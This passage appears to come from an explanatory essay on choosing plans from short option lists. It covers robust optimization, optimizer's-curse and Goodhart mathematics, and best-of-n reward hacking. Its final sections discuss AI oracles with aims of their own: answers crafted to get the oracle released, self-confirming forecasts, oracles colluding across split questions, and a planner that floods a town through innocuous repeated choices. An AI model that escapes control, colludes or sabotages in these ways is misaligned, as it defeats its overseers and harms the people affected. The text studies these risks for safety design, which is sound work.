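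The researchers compared whole sets of strategies by hypervolume, where higher is better. With two objectives, hypervolume is the area covering every result that at least one strategy in the set matches or beats. The same idea extends to more objectives.

| Form of policy | Search method | Robustness (hypervolume, 10,000 futures) | Strategies left after pooling | Performance in the reference future (hypervolume) | Evaluations per search |
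|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | One future | 0.044 | 1 of 90 | 0.283 | 0.5 million |
| Fixed schedule | Five futures | 0.064 | 25 of 291 | 0.268 | 2.5 million |
| Fixed schedule | Robust optimization | 0.058 | 7 of 7 | 0.053 | 15 million |
| Ten-yearly rule | One future | 0.010 | 2 of 48 | 0.348 | 0.1 million |
| Ten-yearly rule | Five futures | 0.142 | 26 of 113 | 0.303 | 0.5 million |
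| Ten-yearly rule | Robust optimization | 0.122 | 6 of 6 | 0.250 | 5 million |
| Yearly rule | One future | 0.153 | 6 of 110 | 0.361 | 0.1 million |
| Yearly rule | Five futures | 0.216 | 58 of 209 | 0.325 | 0.5 million |
| Yearly rule | Robust optimization | 0.190 | 22 of 22 | 0.237 | 5 million |

The pooling column shows which strategies were left after the researchers combined the results of all three methods for each form of policy and removed every strategy that another one beat on robustness. Only 9 of the 248 strategies from the single-future search were left, compared with all 35 from robust optimization. Searching in five futures gave a slightly higher hypervolume than robust optimization in every case, but Bartholomew and Kwakkel caution that this is partly because it produced far more strategies.

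The form of the policy also mattered a great deal. With yearly rules, even the single-future search reached 0.153, more than twice the best figure for fixed schedules. An option list might therefore gain more from entries that specify when to change course, as plan C does for 2045, than from a larger number of rigid entries. The ten-yearly rule is a partial exception, since the single-future search did worse with it than with fixed schedules.

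The ten-yearly rule also gave the clearest sign of trouble with robust optimization. Under that rule, robust optimization found strategies that were better on economic benefit than those from the five-future search, but worse on pollution and reliability. Bartholomew and Kwakkel think this probably happened because the sample of 50 futures favoured heavier use of the lake, and the larger test showed how often heavier use destroyed it. If so, this was a mild case of Goodhart's law in a program optimizing for robustness.

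### The price of robustness

A strategy that copes with many futures is seldom the best one in any particular future, and researchers call the difference in performance the price of robustness. On the lake, this difference was large for robust optimization. Its hypervolume in the reference future was lower than the single-future search's by about 81 per cent for fixed schedules, 28 per cent for the ten-yearly rule and 34 per cent for the yearly rule. The five-future search's hypervolume was only 5 to 13 per cent lower.

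Some of the largest gap may come from the measure, because seven strategies cannot cover as wide a range of results as ninety. The reference figures also make adaptive rules appear to give up less performance for robustness than they do. When Bartholomew and Kwakkel also checked the four difficult futures, they found that the form of the policy did not clearly affect how much performance was given up. They recommend the five-future search for most purposes because it gains much of the robustness with a fraction of the computation, and would keep robust optimization for fixed policies where robustness matters most.

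It is fairer to compare an option list with the best robust strategy that a search can find than with the highest score an unlimited search can reach in the expected future. The second comparison exaggerates how much the list gives up, because a careful planner would already accept a lower score in the expected future to be safe in others.

None of these three lake studies makes that comparison with a list written by people, because programs found every strategy the studies evaluated. The experiment would be simple to run, since ecologists could write ten pollution policies and analysts could test them in the same 10,000 futures.

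Simulation is good for measuring how badly an optimized strategy fails when a known assumption is wrong. Singh and colleagues could report the 11 per cent because they had both a simplified model of the lake and a fuller one. Nobody has the fuller model for a real coast or economy. Even the test in 10,000 futures reused the equation that had guided the search.

The programs also had very little freedom. They could vary only the amount of phosphorus, or the numbers in a type of rule that people had chosen. They could not falsify the water samples or send the waste to the next valley, both of which a capable AI planner searching all courses of action could consider. The lake results therefore probably understate both how much such a planner could exploit a flawed score and how well it could find good plans.

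### When the model leaves something out

Testing plans in more futures does not help if the model omits something that people care about. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), E. Downey Brill, a civil engineer at the University of Illinois, argued that the best plan may lie in the model's inferior region, among plans that other plans beat on every objective the model includes. On the coast, a Pareto set based only on cost and protection would exclude a marsh plan that costs more and protects slightly less than a wall, even if residents prefer the marsh because it keeps their beach.

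Brill's answer was to use the computer to suggest alternatives and stimulate people's own ideas, instead of asking it for the solution. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, developed this into a procedure called Hop, Skip and Jump. It starts by finding the cheapest plan, with cost $c^*$. People then decide how much extra cost, $a$, they would accept, and the program solves a new problem:

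$$\min \sum_{k \in K} x_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{cost}(x) \le c^* + a$$

The set $K$ contains every component the earlier plan used, and $x_k$ is the amount of component $k$. The program now searches for an affordable plan that uses as little of those components as possible while still meeting all the original requirements. If the cheapest coastal plan were a wall and a barrier, the next might rely on marsh and buyouts. The program then adds the new plan's components to $K$ and repeats the search until it finds nothing new or people have enough plans to consider.

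Brill and colleagues tried the procedure on a land-use model from a regional planning commission. It produced plans that scored well on the modelled objectives but arranged the land in drastically different ways. Chang and colleagues also developed a version that picks some components at random and uses as much of them as the cost limit allows. They hoped the unexpected results would give planners new ideas.

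Energy planners now widely use modeling to generate alternatives, according to *G-ORACLE* (2026). It cites Neumann and Brown's work on Europe's power system, which found that designs close to the minimum cost used a varied mix of technologies and left policymakers considerable freedom. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), a study of importing synthetic fuels, warns that methods producing only a handful of alternatives may omit important ones. It instead maps the boundary of all designs within 10 per cent of the lowest cost.

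This approach deals with a flawed proxy more directly than the robust searches do, because people give up a little of the score and choose using criteria that the score leaves out. But it depends on the top score being roughly right. Suppose the best ordinary plan for the coast scores 80 and an embankment that floods the neighbouring town scores 120. A 10 per cent margin then admits only plans that score at least 108. If every such plan diverts water to the neighbours, the agency will get several very different designs with the same fault. Plans written by engineers who were not trying to maximize the score are less likely to have this problem.

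A large set of alternatives is also hard for people to use. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) planned a carbon-free energy supply for Ruhr University Bochum, whose campus uses about as much energy as 12,000 German households. They interviewed 16 people about what mattered to them and turned the answers into eleven measures, including cost, land use and the number of truck deliveries. They used these measures to guide a search at five cost limits, from 1 to 30 per cent above the minimum cost. The search produced 691 alternatives, including the cheapest plan.

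In earlier work on the same campus, participants had found a large set of generated plans difficult to interpret. Bergup and colleagues therefore interviewed eleven people again, asked how they would trade one objective against another, and used the answers to build a formula that ranked all 691 plans for each person. The formula covers far more of what people care about than cost alone does. But it is still a proxy, with weights estimated from interviews, and it determines which few plans anyone is likely to read.

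## How much does choosing from a short list limit optimization?

A planner that picks one plan from a list of ten applies very little optimization. With a longer list it applies more, and the danger can grow faster than the benefit. The best of a thousand ordinary plans is typically only about twice as good as the best of ten. But if a small share of plans get high scores they don't deserve, a list of a thousand may be up to a hundred times as likely to contain one.

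Whether a short list is useful therefore depends on the errors in the proxy objective. If the errors are mild and unrelated to how good the plans are, a longer list gives better results, even though it makes the winning plan's score more misleading. If a few plans have enormous errors, the best list may be very short. This reasoning applies to a single choice, and a planner that chooses repeatedly can accumulate far more selection.

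### Measuring selection

Picking at random from a list of $n$ entries gives each entry a chance of $1/n$. A planner that settles on one entry raises that entry's chance to 1, a factor of $n$. The base-2 logarithm of that factor is the amount of selection in bits, so one choice applies at most $\log_2 n$ bits. This limit is 3 bits for the coastal agency's eight entries, about 3.3 for ten, about 10 for a thousand and about 20 for a million.

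These bits measure only what the planner contributes. They don't include the work the engineers did in rejecting many worse ideas before they wrote the list, or the work of a contractor who searched for and submitted a plan that exploits the agency's formula.

AI developers use a method similar to the option list, called best-of-n sampling. A language model writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, a reward model (a second model trained to predict people's judgements) scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The answers are random draws from the language model. In the coastal example, the plans would be draws from whatever process leads engineers to propose them. Most of the relevant mathematics and nearly all the experiments come from best-of-n sampling, so the evidence concerns short texts rather than plans.

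Researchers measure how far best-of-n moves the result away from its source with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. To calculate it, rank all possible answers by score and let $u$ be the share of the source that scores lower than a given answer. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws falls below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

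$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Ten draws give 1.40 nats (about 2 bits), a hundred give 3.6 nats, and a million give 12.8 nats. The figure for ten is lower than 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) because only the very best answers in the source become ten times as likely, and the ratio is smaller for all the others.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper limit. If a source can produce only two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many draws the developer takes, because most draws are repeats. Similarly, ten nearly identical sea walls give a planner much less to select from than ten different plans. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best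 of $n$ draws beats a fresh draw from the source at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 91 per cent for ten draws.

### What a longer list gains

Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the planner scores every plan perfectly. The chance that all $n$ plans on a list are worth less than $v$ is $F(v)^n$, where $F(v)$ is the chance for one plan. The average value of the best plan is therefore 0.85 for a list of three plans, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and about 4.86 for a million.

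If the quality of plans follows a normal distribution, lengthening the list from ten plans to a million makes the best plan only about three times as good, because very good plans are extremely rare. If a few plans were vastly better than the rest, as the best drug candidates or inventions may be, using a short list would sacrifice much more quality. Assuming a normal distribution therefore favours short lists, even before errors in scoring are considered.

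### The optimizer's curse

Real scores contain errors, and a planner that picks the highest score tends to pick a plan whose score is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and worked out its size. Suppose three plans are equally good, and the agency's estimate of each has an independent normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of one million dollars. The highest of the three estimates will be too high by 0.85 million dollars on average, and the highest of ten would be too high by 1.54 million. These figures match the ones for the best of $n$ plans because, when the plans are equally good, the one with the highest estimate is the one with the largest error.

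A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019) covers the general case. Let $w$ be the plan with the highest estimate and $b$ the plan that is truly best. Writing $\hat v$ for estimates and $v$ for true values,

$$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_w - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

The left inequality holds because no plan is truly better than $b$, and the right one holds because no plan has a higher estimate than $w$. If the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more.

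The disappointment is smaller when one plan is clearly better than the others. If the true values of three plans are one standard deviation apart, the planner finds the best one 73 per cent of the time. Smith and Winkler's correction to the paper (2007) raised their figure for the average overestimate in this case from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations.

Shared errors also reduce the disappointment. The coastal agency scores all its plans with one simulation, and if that simulation exaggerates future storms, it will overrate every flood defence to some degree. This does harm when it favours some plans over others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that adds the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so taking the best of more samples cannot steadily make the results worse.

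*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions. The mistake is to believe the winner's score. The curse is therefore not necessarily an argument for short lists, even though the overestimate grows with the number of options.

To see why, suppose true values and errors are independent and both normal, with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$. The average true value of a plan with score $s$ is

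$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, s.$$

If both variances are 1, a plan's true value is on average half its score. The highest-scoring of ten plans has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. For the highest-scoring of a million, the figures are 6.88 and 3.44, so the overestimate and the true value both roughly triple. If the agency kept its list short only to avoid the curse, its forecast would be more accurate, but its plan would be worse on average.

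Smith and Winkler propose correcting the scores by blending each estimate with what one would have expected of such a plan beforehand. When all the estimates are equally reliable and the prior expectations are the same, this lowers the winner's score without changing which plan wins. When some estimates are less reliable, it pulls those further towards the prior expectation, so an untested barrier with a high score might lose to a familiar wall. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. This is a serious difficulty under deep uncertainty, but it applies to long and short lists alike.

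### When errors are heavy-tailed

The reassuring result depends on large errors being very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than in any exponential distribution, so a single huge value is always a realistic possibility. Losses from natural disasters are often heavy-tailed.

Suppose a plan has a score of 10, which is the sum of its true value and an error. If both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10. If instead the probability density of errors falls only with the cube of their size, an error of 10 is one-eighth as likely as an error of 5, while the distribution of true values is unchanged. A value of 0 with an error of 10 is then about 30,000 times as likely as the even split. In this second case,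 a planner that searches for very high scores will mostly find plans with ordinary values and huge errors.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true value, the average true value of plans that reach the required score approaches the average of all plans as that score rises without limit. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, the average true value instead rises without limit, provided there is no upper limit on how good a plan can be.

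Despite the name, the plan selected in the "catastrophic Goodhart" theorem is only average. A disaster requires that the plans with the most inflated scores also be unusually harmful. The embankment that floods the neighbouring town is an example, because diverting the storm water both raises the plan's score and causes the damage.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied cases where the error and the true value are related. When both are normally distributed, the expected true value keeps rising with stronger optimization as long as the true value varies more than the error. The correlation between score and value among the top scorers still falls to zero, so a vanishing correlation isn't proof of harm. In another example, where the error was heavy-tailed and large errors tended to come with low true values, strong optimization pushed the true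 value down to zero, the model's minimum. The decline was faster when the error's tail was somewhat lighter, so knowing how heavy the tail is is not enough to predict how quickly harm sets in.

Some evidence about which kind of error occurs in practice comes from Kwa and colleagues, who tested two open reward models on 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and a search for texts with extreme scores found only modest ones. These results suggest that the errors were light-tailed, although the researchers doubt that they were independent of true quality. The results also provide little evidence about a simulation of a coast, in which one missing cost could inflate a plan's score by any amount.

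### One bad plan in a thousand

A rare, huge scoring error is a simple model of a heavy tail. Suppose that one plan in every 1,000 has a true value of −100 but scores higher than any correctly scored plan. The planner scores the other 999 correctly, and their true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. People supply $n$ plans, each drawn independently from this mixture, and the planner chooses the one with the highest score.

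The list contains no bad plan with probability $0.999^n$. In that case the planner gets the best of $n$ ordinary plans, whose average value is $m_n$. Otherwise it picks a bad plan and loses 100. The expected value is therefore

$$0.999^n\, m_n - 100\,(1 - 0.999^n).$$

The table compares this case with three milder ones. In the "harmless fools" column, one plan in 1,000 still gets a misleadingly high score, but its true value is 0, which is average.

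| Options on the list | Perfect scores | Independent normal errors | Harmless fools, 1 in 1,000 | Fools that cost 100, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 | −7.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 | −62.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 0.00 | −100 |

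If each option has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 100, the expected value peaks at about 0.66 with six options. Each additional option adds about 0.1 to the expected loss. Going from five options to six improves the best ordinary plan by slightly more than 0.1 on average, but going from six to seven improves it by only 0.085. By twenty options, the planner does worse than someone who picks a plan at random.

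If the plans with misleadingly high scores are harmless, the list can be much longer. The expected value then peaks at about 2.3 with roughly 130 options and drifts back to the average as more are added, as in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. The misleading plans are equally common and equally successful at getting high scores in both columns, so only the damage they do explains the difference.

At the other end of the table, a planner with only one option applies no selection and gets an average result. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* similarly treats uninformed behaviour as useless but benign, because in its model causing a catastrophe takes competence.

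The best length depends heavily on how common the bad plans are. If they make up one plan in 10,000, the expected result peaks at 1.75, with a list of about 40 options. If they make up one in 100, every added option makes the expected result worse, and the agency should do without the planner. Nobody knows how common bad plans are in practice. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the point where further optimization turns harmful can't be located in advance, since finding it would require a mathematical description of what people want. The agency could still choose a cautious length, but it couldn't use this arithmetic to show that six options was right.

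Average acceptability can rise and then fall as the list gets longer, even when none of the options is disastrous. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces a good answer 49 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 49 per cent of the time and a poor one 2 per cent of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score used to choose between answers ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, but ranks the poor one highest. A single draw has an average acceptability of 0.74. Choosing the highest-scoring of four draws raises the average to 0.84, but choosing the highest-scoring of a hundred lowers it to 0.47.

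### Rises and falls in experiments

The single peak in these examples is an instance of a more general result. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of best-of-n changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

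They also tested this with small language models. In one experiment, they took 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relationship between score and quality among the highest-scoring ones. Even when this affected only the top 5 per cent, ordinary best-of-n did worse from about 50 samples onwards, and a more cautious selection rule did about 10 per cent better. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true quality. In some runs, a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In several runs, the true quality rose and then fell as the number of samples increased.

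Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found similar curves on mathematics and science questions, where they could check the answers. As they increased the number of samples from 1 to 1,024, the accuracy of best-of-n improved at first, then typically fell while scores kept rising. The distribution of scores near the top also varied widely between prompts, so no single number of samples would suit every question. A fixed rule such as "never more than ten options" is likely to be too strict for some decisions and too loose for others.

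Sriraman and Block (2026) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They prove a limit on how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison method. One part of this limit grows with the number of samples and reflects how often the score misjudges which of two typical answers is better. The other part shrinks with more samples, because good answers become easier to find. When the number of samples is chosen to balance the two parts, no other way of selecting from samples does much better in the worst case.

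That result is little reassurance about catastrophes, because Sriraman and Block measure how often one answer beats another. A slightly worse plan and one that destroys the town both count as one loss. In the example with harmful fools, a list of ten would score very well by this measure, since the planner picks a bad plan only 1 per cent of the time. But those bad plans take away about two thirds of the value the best of ten would otherwise provide.

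### A safety bound for any planner

A short list also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the planner scores its options. Let $B_i$ be the event that entry $i$ would be catastrophic if people carried it out as written. The planner can choose a catastrophic entry only if the list contains at least one, so

$$P(\text{the chosen entry is catastrophic}) \;\le\; P(B_1 \text{ or } B_2 \text{ or} \dots \text{or } B_n) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(B_i).$$

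The last step holds because adding the separate chances counts any overlap more than once. If each of ten entries has a one-in-1,000 chance of being catastrophic, the chance that the planner chooses a catastrophic one is at most 1 per cent.

The proof doesn't depend on the planner's intelligence, score or intentions, or on the entries being independent. If all ten plans relied on the same faulty soil survey, they might all fail together, but the total risk would still be no more than the sum of the plans' individual risks.

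Under this bound, when the entries are equally risky, each extra bit of selection doubles the number of entries and so at most doubles the chance of a catastrophe. In the worst case, ten bits (1,024 entries) can turn a one-in-1,000 danger into a near certainty. Sriraman and Block rely on the same fact about best-of-n, which can make any answer at most $n$ times as likely as it was in the source. An unlimited search has no useful bound of this kind, because the risks of all possible plans add up to far more than 1.

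The most important assumption is that people carry out the chosen entry as written. If the planner fills in the details of a vague entry, such as the movable barrier, the relevant risk is the chance that at least one of the designs it could specify is catastrophic. Ten vague entries could then be as dangerous as a search through millions of plans.

The planner must also have no influence except through its choice. If it can add a message, change an entry or affect how people carry out the plan, the original chances no longer apply. The same is true if people rewrite the list in response to the planner's scores, because the revised entries may carry different risks from those the agency assessed. The sum should also include the null option, since keeping the old sea wall may be riskier than most other entries.

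Finally, someone has to estimate each plan's chance of causing a catastrophe. A short list helps, because a team with a fixed budget can examine each of ten plans far more closely than each of a thousand. But a chance as low as one in 1,000 is hard to establish from experience. To support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, the agency would need records of about 3,000 comparable plans with no catastrophes. If the true chance were one in 100, the bound for ten entries would rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

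## Does a list of safe answers hold against an AI with aims of its own?

The calculations so far mostly assumed that the planner tries to maximize the score people gave it. An AI might instead have aims of its own, since training doesn't reliably give a system the goal its developers intended. Such an AI could pick a plan for reasons unrelated to the score, and its developers might not notice.

A list still limits the damage from a single choice, because whatever the AI's aims, carrying out its choice as written can't be worse than carrying out the worst entry. The protection weakens when people consult the AI repeatedly, because they have checked each entry but not the combinations. It also depends on how well people understand the entries. Nearly all the work on this subject is theoretical and concerns oracles, AIs that only answer questions, so applying it to plans takes some care.

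### Rewarding an AI for picking the right stock

Armstrong called an AI that has to choose among a few predetermined answers a "selective oracle". In one example, the AI again has to pick which of 1,000 stocks will rise most in a year. At the end of the year, someone enters the chosen stock's rank, and the AI's only goal is to make that number as low as possible. This design is attractive because nobody has to define truth or accuracy in terms a machine can use.

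This goal places no limits on how the low number comes about. Armstrong therefore wanted people to isolate the AI physically, let it communicate only its answer, and reset it completely between questions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke developed the low-bandwidth oracle along the same lines. In their version of the stock example, the reward for naming stock $o$ is

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1},$$

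where $L$ is the list of permitted answers, $|L|$ is the number of answers on it, and $r(o)$ is the rank the stock achieves. The best stock earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0. Out of 1,000 stocks, the one in tenth place earns 990/999, or about 0.99. A stock that triples in price earns no more than one that narrowly beats the rest, so the oracle gains nothing from an extreme result.

People don't have to tell the oracle this formula. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what its questioners want, which would let them ask for things they can recognize but not define. In the coastal example, a list of eight plans and a promise that officials will judge the result in five years would be a complete question. The oracle would then choose the plan that will look best to those officials. Their verdict is another proxy objective, since they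 may never hear about the flooding in the next town.

### If one answer would free the AI

The formal model of the low-bandwidth oracle starts just after someone has asked a question. The oracle chooses one output from the set $\{o_1, o_2, \dots, o_n, e\}$. An ordinary output $o_i$ ends the episode and earns some reward. The output $e$ eventually leads people to release the oracle, which then gets the highest possible reward, more than any ordinary output can earn.

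Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one such output $e$ exists and that the oracle is intelligent enough to find it, but they don't try to work out what $e$ might be. They chose these pessimistic assumptions because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones. Without a list, an oracle that maximizes its reward returns $e$ every time.

The low-bandwidth design gives the oracle a list $L = \{l_1, l_2, \dots, l_m\}$ that does not contain $e$. The oracle would still prefer $e$ but cannot return it.

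That argument is sound, and the only difficulty left is making sure that $e$ is not on the list. For general questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. A list of written plans has an advantage over a length limit because a person can read every entry, whereas the limit also allows strings that nobody has read.

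However, the only harm the model covers is freeing an AI. A list could meet the model's conditions and still include an embankment that floods the neighbouring town, so people still have to check the entries for every other kind of damage.

The design also depends on the oracle's reward being episodic, meaning that the oracle cares only about the reward for its next answer and not about the state of the world many questions later. Otherwise, it might give a series of answers that are each safe but together lead to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle may therefore want to escape, but only to increase its current reward. Their guarantee does not cover an AI with long-term plans, and they offer no test for distinguishing such an AI from an episodic one.

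Simon Fischer's *how to safely use an optimizer* makes a more pessimistic assumption, that the AI may return answers that score well on the objective people gave it while pursuing an entirely different one. Adjusting the reward may achieve nothing against such an AI, so the protection has to come from limiting the answers it can return.

### Answers that make themselves true

A self-confirming answer comes true because someone gave it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains that this matters for safety because an oracle that people judge by its accuracy has an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable.

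Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with 26 fictional companies contains a simple example. When investors see the forecast, a company's profit is 70 per cent of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60 per cent of the forecast itself. If $c$ is the profit without a forecast and $x$ is the forecast, the actual profit is $0.7c + 0.6x$. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6, so the prediction is wrong. A forecaster who wanted to be exactly right would solve

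$$x = 0.7c + 0.6x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = 1.75c = 10.5.$$

The forecast of 10.5 is accurate, but only because the oracle made it.

This example has only one such forecast, but Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, points out that many different answers may each be accurate once people hear them. An oracle could then decide which of those answers comes true. Heitzig objects to that power, not to influence as such, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced.

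According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), an oracle with a lot of freedom in how it phrases its answers may well find wording that makes its prediction come true. A fixed list of answers removes that freedom, but just naming an entry can still change what happens.

A prediction can also make itself false when people act on its warning. The same paper notes that people who ask about future risks want such self-negating predictions. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) considers how likely an influential market oracle's predictions are to negate themselves.

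Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best. The list must contain a blank answer, $\varnothing$, and the condition is

$$\underset{o' \in L}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(o') \mid o = \varnothing\right] \;=\; \underset{o' \in L}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(o')\right].$$

The left side is the answer that would have scored best if the oracle had said nothing, and the right side is the answer that scores best when people hear it and react to it.

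Suppose the list has three stocks and, without any announcement, A would gain 8 per cent, B 6 per cent and C 4 per cent. The table applies the ranking formula to three ways investors might react. The numbers are invented.

| Stock named | Reward if the oracle had stayed silent | Reward if naming a stock adds 1 point to its gain | Reward if naming a stock adds 5 points | Reward if naming a stock subtracts 3 points |
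|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If naming a stock adds only one point, A remains the best answer and the condition holds. It also holds if naming a stock subtracts three points. In that case, the oracle can't name the stock that ends up on top, but A is still its best choice.

If naming a stock adds five points, the condition fails. Any stock the oracle names will finish first, so all three answers earn the full reward. An oracle with no other aims has no reason to prefer one answer over another. An oracle that has some other reason to prefer C can name C and still earn the full reward, with a record that looks perfect.

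Choosing a plan for the coast is close to this last case. Suppose the agency asks which plan its officials will consider best five years from now. Whichever plan the oracle names gets the money and staff, and the others are not carried out. Unless the chosen plan fails visibly, the officials will have little reason to think another would have been better.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest judging such choices against a random alternative. To choose a research project, for example, people can fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does. In *Contest*, Armstrong applied a simpler version to a million possible AI safety projects, in which the oracle is rewarded if people judge after a year that its team has done better.

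The simpler version also gives the oracle little incentive to look for extremes. A team that is better than 99 per cent of the others beats a random team about 99 per cent of the time, so finding the very best team would raise the oracle's expected reward by only about one percentage point. But being named could still help a team, for instance by attracting better staff, unless people conceal which of the two teams the oracle chose. And a town with one sea front can't build two complete defences to see which works better.

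### Two safe answers can make a dangerous pair

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that answers that are each safe can be dangerous together, as two medicines can. A bit is a single yes or no, so there are $2^5 = 32$ possible messages of five bits. Suppose people are confident that none of these messages is dangerous. These people now have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits, and they are tempted to ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five.

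When people split a question between two oracles, each oracle chooses from a list of 32 safe messages. Together, the two choices select one of $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ combinations, so people read a ten-bit message when they had been prepared to trust only five-bit ones. Some combinations may be unsafe even if every message on the list is safe by itself.

If some ten-bit message would lead people to release both oracles, each oracle can gain by supplying its half. A single oracle that cares about its total reward over two questions has the same incentive.

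Keeping the oracles apart may not stop them from working together. In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong argues that oracles could cooperate without communicating if each one reasons that similar systems will reach the same conclusion. Low-bandwidth oracles could then jointly produce something none of them could alone. Armstrong adds that this wouldn't happen automatically and would depend on how the oracles make decisions, their incentives and the precautions people take.

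### Twenty choices from ten options

A planner would probably make many decisions. If an agency has ten options and asks the planner to choose one every year for twenty years, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences. Specifying one takes $20 \times \log_2 10$, or about 66 bits. A million reviewers who each read one sequence per second would need about three million years to read them all. The safety bound from the previous section would have to add up the risks of these sequences instead of the risks of the individual entries.

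A planner can make a harmful series of choices without sending a secret message. Suppose that one of the ten options is to put off repairs to the sea wall for a year and spend the money on pumps. This is sensible once, but if the planner chooses it twenty times in a row, the town will have excellent pumps and a ruined wall. An AI that aimed to flood the town could do so without ever choosing an option that looked strange.

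The task is sometimes easier than the figure of $10^{20}$ makes it look. If only the number of times the agency used each option mattered, and not the order, there would be about ten million combinations. A fast simulation could test all of them, but only for the harms it includes.

People can also review the choices at the start of each year. They already know what the planner has chosen so far, so they need to consider only ten ways of continuing. That makes 200 reviews over twenty years, which is feasible. But every step may look acceptable until the agency reaches a point where all ten continuations are bad, so reviewers also need to ask which future choices each option would close off.

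Another solution is to make the entries longer. A plan that covers all twenty years, and specifies in advance when the agency should change course, replaces twenty choices with one. The people who write it then have to think through the whole sequence themselves, and the agency can't use anything it learns later unless the plan allows for it.

### Settling each answer before asking the next

To prevent dangerous combinations of answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose running the oracles one at a time. People check the first oracle's answer, give it its reward and shut it down before running the second. The first oracle has received all its reward before anyone reads the second half of a dangerous message, so helping to complete the message can't raise that reward.

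This works only if people can check the first answer by itself. Suppose an agency wants the best of 1,024 barrier designs, and the first answer gives five bits, which pick out a group of 32. The agency can't check that the best design is in that group without already knowing which design is best. Engineers can more easily settle which of two steels corrodes more slowly in salt water, because they can test both. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can break into small parts and check one part at a time.

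Checking answers one after another is slow. A choice among 1,024 designs can be made directly, as one question, or split into ten yes-or-no questions, which would take ten years if each took a year to settle. The coastal defences are supposed to last fifty years, so if settling a decision means waiting to see whether they do, settling twenty in a row would take a thousand years.

The agency could judge each choice after a year instead, but then it would reward whatever looks good after a year, and putting off the repairs always does. An oracle that cares only about the current episode has no reason to hide anything here, but it also has none to warn anyone about the wall. The condition that prevents long-term scheming also removes the AI's interest in long-term results, so people have to look after those themselves.

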